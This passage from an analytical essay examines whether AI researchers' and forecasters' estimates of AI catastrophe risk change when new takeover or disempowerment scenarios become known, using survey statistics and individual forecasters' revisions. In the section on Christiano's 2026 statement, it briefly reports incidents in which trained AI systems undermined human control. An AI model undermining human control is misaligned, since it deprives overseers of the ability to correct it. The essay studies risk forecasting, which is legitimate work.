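None of these comparisons follows the same people over time. Estimates also differ far more between groups than they changed within any group. In 2022 the researchers' median was more than ten times the superforecasters', although the researchers' questions were broader and had no deadline. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience an adapted version of the extinction question, and the mean answer before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. A small change in who answers could easily hide the effect of a new scenario.

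### What the flat medians are compatible with

The most precise comparison is between 2022 and 2023, when none of the scenarios in the table first appeared. It therefore can't show how researchers revise their estimates when a scenario is published, but it gives an idea of how much the estimates change without one. Some researchers may still have first encountered an older scenario in 2023, when the open letters on AI risk attracted attention.

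The period from 2016 to 2022 is more relevant. If researchers did recognise the scenarios from 2019 and 2021, an unchanged median risk estimate is consistent with rescaling only within catastrophe, with new scenarios displacing old ones, or with new scenarios taking probability from the catch-all. Full rescaling and addition both predict that the median would rise.

But many of the researchers may never have come across these scenarios, in which case they had no reason to revise their estimates in response. Christiano and Critch posted them on AI safety forums, and Field concludes that many AI experts have had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts.

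The median is also imprecise, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose the typical respondent rounds to the nearest 5%, so that a stated 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. If a respondent assigned new scenarios a total of 5.1% and rescaled fully, their estimate of total risk could rise from 2.5% to 7.5%, and they would still answer "5%" both times.

The median estimate fell from 5% to 2% in 2019 and then returned to 5%, which is more likely to reflect a change in wording, or in who answered, than two large changes of mind. Most respondents in 2019 had a different definition of machine intelligence, under which machines had to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The rise from 2% to 5% would also fit full rescaling if new scenarios had received a probability of about 3.1%, and multi-agent failure did appear in that period.

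#### One mean fell

The mean for the "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If these answers were about as spread out as those to the extinction question, the five-point fall in the mean is nearly five times its standard error, so it probably wasn't due to chance alone.

None of the five patterns lowers total risk, so the fall must have some other cause. Respondents in 2023 seem to have moved towards the middle of the five-part scale without becoming much less worried about extinction. Grace and colleagues found that extremely good outcomes had lost probability too, which suggests that growing optimism didn't cause the fall. The two extinction questions didn't show a similar fall, as one mean rose by half a point and the other fell by about one. The wider range of conferences in 2023 probably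 had little to do with the fall.

### Could the survey have detected a scenario at 1%?

Suppose that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys every researcher had recognised a new scenario, given it 1% and rescaled fully. Each person's total risk would have risen by 1% of whatever they had previously assigned to "no catastrophe". The mean answer to the extinction question in 2022 was 15.7%, so it should have risen by:

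0.01 × (100 − 15.7) = 0.84 percentage points

The new mean would have been about 16.5%. Under addition it would have been 16.7%. The observed mean was 16.2%, which is closer to full rescaling than to no change, but the uncertainty makes this meaningless. The 2022 answers had a standard deviation of 22.1 points across 149 people, and the 2023 answers had one of 23 points across 1,321 people. The standard error of the difference between the two means is therefore:

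√(22.1²/149 + 23²/1321) = 1.92 percentage points

The observed rise was 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.3 to +4.3. The interval includes zero and the rises that full rescaling predicts for a scenario at 1% (0.84 points) and for one at 5%.

With these samples, the chance of a statistically significant result would have been about 7% if the true rise was 0.84 points, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. An 80% chance would require a true rise of about 5.4 points, which means a new scenario with a probability of roughly 6.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.84-point rise, about 11,200 people would have to answer the question in each survey, four times as many as took any part in the 2023 survey.

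Surveying the same people twice would require far fewer respondents, because most of the spread comes from lasting disagreement between them. If the changes in individual answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 1,100 people would be enough.

The respondents who answered zero might be more informative than the mean. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 0%. They had no probability on older scenarios to move to a new one, so they could not rescale within catastrophe, displace older scenarios or draw on the catch-all. If they give a new scenario any probability, their total must rise. A fall in the share of zeros among the same people would therefore suggest that some had recognised a new danger or stopped ruling out an old one.

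### Scenarios that the questions leave out

So far we have assumed that each survey question covers the new scenario. If a question doesn't, the measured total can fall even when everyone rescales fully, because the old scenarios lose probability to a new one that isn't counted.

The panel's definition of a catastrophe has this problem. Gradual disempowerment or a coup could cost people all their influence without killing a tenth of them within five years. Suppose an expert gives 10% to a catastrophe as the panel defines it, then recognises that a bloodless coup is possible and assigns it 1%. Full rescaling would lower their estimate of a catastrophe to 9.9%, even though they now see more ways for AI to ruin the future.

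The AI Impacts wording is broader, since it includes severe and permanent disempowerment. But the AI Impacts question about human inability to control AI would exclude a coup in which the AI does what its owner wants. Grace also suspects that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment". Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, so people answering the same question may be including different scenarios in their estimates.

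The "extremely bad" question is about the effects of machines that outperform people at everything, so it also doesn't clearly cover a disaster that happens before such machines exist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

### Faster progress can produce the same rise

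A rise in total risk estimates would not by itself show full rescaling or addition, because people might also have raised their estimates after coming to expect faster AI progress. The panel's experts gave a median probability of catastrophe by 2100 of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Suppose a forecaster agrees with both medians and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance. Their total risk is 3.6%. If they recognise a new scenario that the definition covers, give it 1% and rescale fully, the total rises to 4.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 32%, without recognising anything new, would increase the total by the same amount. Forecasters have had good reason to make a revision of that size. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025.

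The panellists' explanations also focus on speed. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the population. Both considerations are reasons to change the probability of scenarios that people already recognise.

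Other panellists gave the reason that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, with AI responsible for 10 of those 15 points. If they decide that AI would also play a part in half of the remaining cases, their AI total rises to 12.5%. Their overall risk is still 15%, because they have reclassified some pandemics or wars as AI catastrophes.

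Even so, expecting AI sooner doesn't seem to have made AI researchers as a group more pessimistic. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the answers about extinction hardly changed. Neither of the repeated extinction questions had a deadline, so if a researcher was already fairly sure that such machines would arrive eventually, an earlier date affects the answer only by leaving less time to prepare.

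Researchers' concern may have grown since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. But the two questions are quite different, and support for slowing down doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

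### People who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring how individual researchers revised their risk estimates. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. But they used the matched answers to study when people expected advanced AI. For the question about good and bad outcomes, they combined returning and new respondents, so the 2% median doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

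The forecasts of when AI would arrive show that a stable group figure can be misleading. The date for a 50% chance of advanced AI was 2058 among all respondents in 2016 and 2060 among new respondents in 2019. Among the 49 people who answered both times, it moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this larger shift wasn't statistically significant, but the risk figures could conceal similar shifts.

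The expert panel provides similar data, though again not about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. Participants predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although these rises were small, 15% of participants raised their prediction by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

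Both 2025 scenarios were published before the panel's first survey, so these revisions can't show the effect of publishing them. The revisions do support the rival explanation for any rise in risk estimates over the same months, which is that people had come to expect more from AI in general. If the institute repeats its catastrophe questions, it can also compare each person's risk estimates over time.

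### Does thinking about more dangers raise the total?

If recognising new scenarios raises estimates of total risk, people who have thought more about AI should give higher estimates. In 2023, respondents who had thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Grace reports that those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. A small difference fits full rescaling, but it could also arise because people who were already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

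The 2023 survey contains a better comparison because it assigned questions to respondents at random. About half rated their concern about eleven AI-related scenarios before the survey mentioned extinction. The list included false information, worsening inequality, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and dangerous groups using it to make engineered viruses. The other half didn't see the list. If it made people think of more routes to catastrophe, the first half should have given higher estimates in the later extinction questions.

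For the question about any future AI advances, each half would contain about 660 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 3.5 percentage points. AI Impacts released code for reanalysing the survey in December 2024, so the comparison should be fairly easy to make. Most respondents had presumably heard of the listed dangers already, so a difference would be evidence of unpacking more than of awareness growth. It would still measure how much a reminder alone can change AI researchers' total risk estimates, and any rise attributed to a new scenario would have to be larger than that.

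## What do individual forecasters' revisions show?

Published revisions by individual forecasters provide very little evidence for or against reverse Bayesianism, because most concern scenarios the forecaster already recognised. The most informative case is Paul Christiano, who gave a single figure for AI risk in 2021 and a longer list of figures in 2023. His revision fits addition if the extra items were new to him, and reverse Bayesianism if they were already part of a broader category he had in mind. His remarks from 2021 favour the second reading.

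None of the forecasters below provided all three of these for a scenario they had just recognised: two estimates, a breakdown by scenario, and a reason for the change.

### Christiano's longer list

In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He had already factored in the chance that alignment succeeds. He used "alignment" to mean that an AI system tries to do what people want.

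In 2023 he gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his breakdown:

- 15%: humans build AI systems that take over.
- 7%: those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build eventually does.
- 9%: most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism.
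- 15%: humanity ruins its future in some other way during a period of rapid change, for example by driving itself crazy or creating a permanent dystopia.

The 2021 figure best matches the first item, because Christiano associated alignment with the early transition to advanced AI, when people still have to deal with the risks themselves. Treating the figure as a probability of 15%, the middle of his range, keeps the arithmetic simple.

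If the other three items, 31% in all, were new to him in 2023, full rescaling would have cut the first item from 15% to 10.4% and the chance of avoiding lasting damage from 85% to 58.7%. His actual figures were 15% and 54%, exactly what addition would give. On that assumption, total risk rose from 15% to 46%, which rules out the three patterns that would have left it at 15%.

But Christiano seems to have had most of these dangers in mind already. He told Filan that misalignment accounts for only a minority of the potential humanity will fail to achieve, so he can't have thought of the other 85% as entirely good futures. He also described a nuclear war that people might blame on AI because AI had squeezed centuries of change into a few years. Apart from misalignment, he was most afraid that people might go wrong in working out what they want once AI does much of the thinking. These remarks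 closely match the 2023 items on war and on humanity driving itself crazy, although he put no numbers on them in 2021.

If all 31 points were already somewhere in the 85%, Christiano only divided an old category into 31% and 54%. Its total stayed the same, as the rule for refinements requires. The verdict also depends on whether the 2021 figure covered only the first item or any AI takeover, which had 22% in 2023:

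| What the 2021 figure covered | The other 2023 items | Ratio to the rest, 2021 | Ratio to the rest, 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI that humans build | New (expansion) | 15 to 85, or 0.18 | 15 to 54, or 0.28 | Addition |
| Takeover by AI that humans build | Already in the 85% (refinement) | 0.18 | 15 to 85, or 0.18 | Follows the rule |
| Any AI takeover | New (expansion) | 0.18 | 22 to 54, or 0.41 | A mixture: addition, plus a higher estimate for takeover |
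| Any AI takeover | Already in the 85% (refinement) | 0.18 | 22 to 78, or 0.28 | A higher estimate for takeover |

"The rest" means every old possibility other than the one the 2021 figure covered. The second row seems the most likely, but the numbers are too rough to exclude the others. Even full rescaling is possible. It would require a starting figure of 21.7%, which looks slightly too high for a range of 10% to 20%. But Christiano was estimating a loss of value, and he thought even complete misalignment would destroy slightly less than all value. If it would destroy 90%, an expected loss of 20% implies a 22% chance of misalignment.

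Christiano's figures also vary without any change in awareness. Aird (2020), a database of published risk estimates, lists a 2019 estimate of about 10% from him, with his warning that he would give different numbers if asked again. In 2023 he said that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. The difference between 15% and 10.4% is smaller than that variation, so it means little.

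Another difficulty is that Christiano's early estimate relied partly on an argument about how many such dangers there could be. According to *Why AI risk might be solved*, he reasoned that only a few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, or no value would be left, so any particular candidate should start with a low probability. Someone who accepts this argument and then meets several credible new dangers could lower their estimate for each danger to make room for the others, or could decide that the argument was too optimistic and raise their estimates for the old dangers too. In the second case, awareness growth would have prompted a change of mind about the old scenarios, and a list of probabilities wouldn't separate that change of mind from the awareness growth itself.

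### When addition makes sense

Critch's estimates, by contrast, are clearly itemised but come from a single date. In his 2024 post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and goes extinct as a result. The additional 50% that Kulveit and colleagues quoted was for "industrial dehumanization", in which people gradually hand the economy over to machines until it no longer keeps humans alive. The two figures left a 15% chance that humanity survives to 2050.

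When a reader asked whether the two scenarios overlapped, Critch gave an explicit rule for separating them, which most published estimates lack. He counts extinction through industrial dehumanization in the 35% if a loss of control leads to it, so the 50% covers only futures in which nobody loses control of AGI.

Suppose that Critch had once considered only loss of control, and later added industrial dehumanization. Working backwards from his 2024 figures, each pattern implies a different starting point:

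| | Loss of control | Industrial dehumanization | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Earlier estimate implied by full rescaling | 70% | not on the list | 30% |
| Earlier estimate implied by addition | 35% | not on the list | 65% |

Addition is more reasonable here. Industrial dehumanization, as Critch defines it, can cause extinction only if people have kept control of the early systems. Thinking of a new danger shouldn't change the probability of the event it depends on, so the chance of losing control should stay at 35%. The same reasoning applies to superhuman AI in the earlier example of gradual disempowerment.

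The coup in the earlier example prevented a later takeover, but industrial dehumanization comes after the old danger, so it can only take probability from futures that had seemed safe. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could describe this as a refinement too, in which Critch divided an old 65% for "no loss of control" into 50% and 15%.

Critch's post contains no earlier probabilities, so we can't check which pattern he followed. He wrote that around 2015 and 2016 he concluded that risks from many interacting AI systems would be even more neglected than risks from a single one. Because he had been thinking about related dangers for so long, any revision shortly before 2024 probably wasn't due to awareness growth.

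### New views of old scenarios

#### Christiano in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano gave new estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) contrasted his warning with his long-standing belief that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe.

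His 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of takeover had no calendar deadline, so these figures don't necessarily show a large increase in the total risk he sees. If he still held that view, the new estimate would put about two-thirds of the risk in the next three years. The whole change could therefore come from expecting powerful AI sooner. In 2021 he gave only a 5% to 10% chance that AI would be able to make most human work much faster within ten years.

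The reasons in his statement also concern a familiar scenario. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research, which could rapidly improve AI further, and he cites recent incidents as evidence that training can produce AI systems that undermine human control. In 2021 he expected that, by default, failure would mean the world going wrong gradually while people understood less and less of what was happening. He probably now considers sudden takeover, the oldest of the five scenarios, more likely relative to the gradual ones than he did in 2021. If so, the ratio between the probabilities of two old scenarios changed a good deal, and the change wasn't due to a new scenario. He published no breakdown in 2026, so we can't calculate the size of the change.

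#### Carlsmith and Shah

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first drafted in 2021, covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, puts his original estimate at roughly 5% by 2070 and notes that he raised it to more than 10% a year later. The summary gives no reason for the change. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith had called the 5% "highly-unstable".

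A rise in total risk from 5% to 10% could fit full rescaling, as any rise could, if the new scenario was given a probability of 5.3%. That scenario would have to involve power-seeking AI, because adding one outside the report's scope, such as a coup by human leaders, would have lowered the estimate slightly.

Carlsmith's breakdown can't show whether risk estimates rescaled proportionally, because its items are steps in one argument. He assigned each of the six steps a probability and multiplied them together, so raising each probability by about an eighth would double the result. The breakdown gives no ratios between rival scenarios to compare, and a new route to catastrophe would have no separate entry. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that breaking the risk down in this way may lead people to underestimate it. It cites a similar concern from Nate Soares,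 who thought it might be more natural to list alternative routes.

By 2025 Carlsmith knew of other routes. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists work on AI-enabled coups among the achievements of a research team he had led. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee, and that he also cared about AI-powered authoritarianism. But comparing his worry with that of his new colleagues doesn't show how his own estimates had changed.

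Rohin Shah's revision is less well documented, but the reason for it is clearer. Aird's database lists Shah's estimate as about a 5% chance that AI systems working against humans cause an existential catastrophe. Aird believed that Shah raised this to about 9% in 2020 after becoming more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI progress jumps suddenly. Such jumps were already central to the oldest takeover stories, so on Aird's reading, Shah was reconsidering an old scenario.

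#### Ord's unchanged estimate

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he declined to give new numbers and said that none of his estimates had moved very far. He thought that racing between companies had increased the risk from AI and that government interest had reduced it. He thought the shift to language models had mixed effects, partly because the classic takeover scenario in his book did not directly apply to them.

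If other AI scenarios gained the probability that the classic one lost, an unchanged total could fit either rescaling within catastrophe or displacement. Ord didn't say whether this had happened. He also explained that he had usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Rounded this way, "1 in 10" covers about 3% to 32%, so it could hide a much larger revision than the rounding in the surveys could.

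His categories would also hide some new scenarios. He discussed how language models could help terrorists engineer a pandemic, but he did so under pandemics, which had a separate estimate of about 1 in 30. If he had raised that figure, his estimate for "unaligned AI" could have stayed the same or fallen even though he now saw another way for AI to contribute to a catastrophe.

#### A blogger's arithmetic

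The most complete figures come from a blogger's 2026 post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, which gives an estimate up from 3.38% the year before. The blogger estimated the probabilities of eleven claims, any one of which would prevent doom if true, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that people can align a superintelligence. The blogger combined these probabilities into an "inside view", then adjusted it for outside considerations, including the opinions of superforecasters.

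| Outcome | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, inside view | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| Narrow escape, inside view | 7.28% | 14.58% |
| Safe by a wide margin, inside view | 55.18% | 43.20% |
| Ratio of safe to narrow escape | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Doom after outside adjustments | 3.38% | 17.42% |

The headline total rose by 14 percentage points, mostly because the blogger changed method. They had previously reduced their inside view by a factor of more than ten, and now gave it a weight of 40%, with 60% for superforecasters. Applying the new method to the old inside view would have given 15.5%, so new evidence about the eleven claims accounts for only about two of the 14 points. The post adds no new scenario, though a reader who saw only the change in the total could attribute it to full rescaling with a new scenario at 14.5%.

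The ratios still changed considerably. On a log scale, the fall from 7.6 to 3.0 is more than three times the change that displacement of A produced in the running example. The blogger had become less confident that intelligence leads to moral goodness, but more confident that people would notice and stop a misaligned AGI in time. A year of ordinary learning can therefore change a person's ratios by much more than most of the effects we would look for in a test of reverse Bayesianism.

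### Classifying the revisions

| Forecaster | Catastrophe covered | Estimates | Apparent source of the change | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 to 2023 | Loss from misalignment, then any irreversible mistake | 10–20%, then 46% | A longer list, mostly of known dangers | Addition, or a refinement that follows the rule |
| Christiano, 2023 to 2026 | AI takeover, then loss of control within three years | 22%, then 15% | New view of an old scenario | Cannot tell |
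| Critch, 2024 | Human extinction | 85%, no earlier figure | A second scenario he had known for years | Cannot tell |
| Carlsmith, 2021 to 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, then over 10% | Unknown | Cannot tell |
| Shah, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | 5%, then 9% | New view of an old scenario | None, since no scenario was new |
| Ord, 2020 to 2024 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | 10%, then no new figure | Mixed evidence about old scenarios | Cannot tell |
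| Washington blogger, 2025 to 2026 | "Doom", with no single definition | 3.38%, then 17.42% | Mostly a change of method | None, since no scenario was new |

This table does not include the 2025 scenarios. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author wrote in January 2026 that disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, in an essay reproduced in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). But this is a single combined judgement, with no earlier figure to compare it with and no separate estimates for gradual and sudden routes.

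### How far to trust these cases

Six people can't represent AI forecasters in general, and they chose when to publish. Someone whose estimate barely moved has less reason to write about it than someone whose estimate rose fivefold. Writing for the public may also have affected what they reported. Carlsmith acknowledged that working at an AI company can restrict what people say in public and distort what they believe, and Christiano published his 2026 figures while joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

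The cases aren't independent either. Aird warned that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the worry that readers could anchor too strongly on Ord's numbers. If several forecasters revised in the same way, they might only be following one another.

A forecaster's estimate can appear to change when only the definition of the outcome has changed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, put the chance of doom at 10% to 20%, and noted that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. A day later, Semafor reported that he considered 10% a reasonable estimate for extinction. A reader comparing the two might conclude that Hinton had become more optimistic, although extinction is a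 narrower outcome. Hinton called such numbers a wild guess. In a 2014 interview, according to Aird, Stuart Armstrong first gave a two-thirds chance that humanity survives AI, then changed it to 50% for an AI that is actually superintelligent.

People may also misremember why they changed their minds. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift in attention towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power, and notes that people have written little about the reasons. Its author suspects that some are sociological. A forecaster who changed their estimate because others did might sincerely attribute the change to discovering a scenario they had known about for years. The Washington blogger's case is easier to check because the 2025 article recorded the earlier probabilities and the method behind them. Without that record, the past year's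 AI news would have seemed enough to explain the whole increase.
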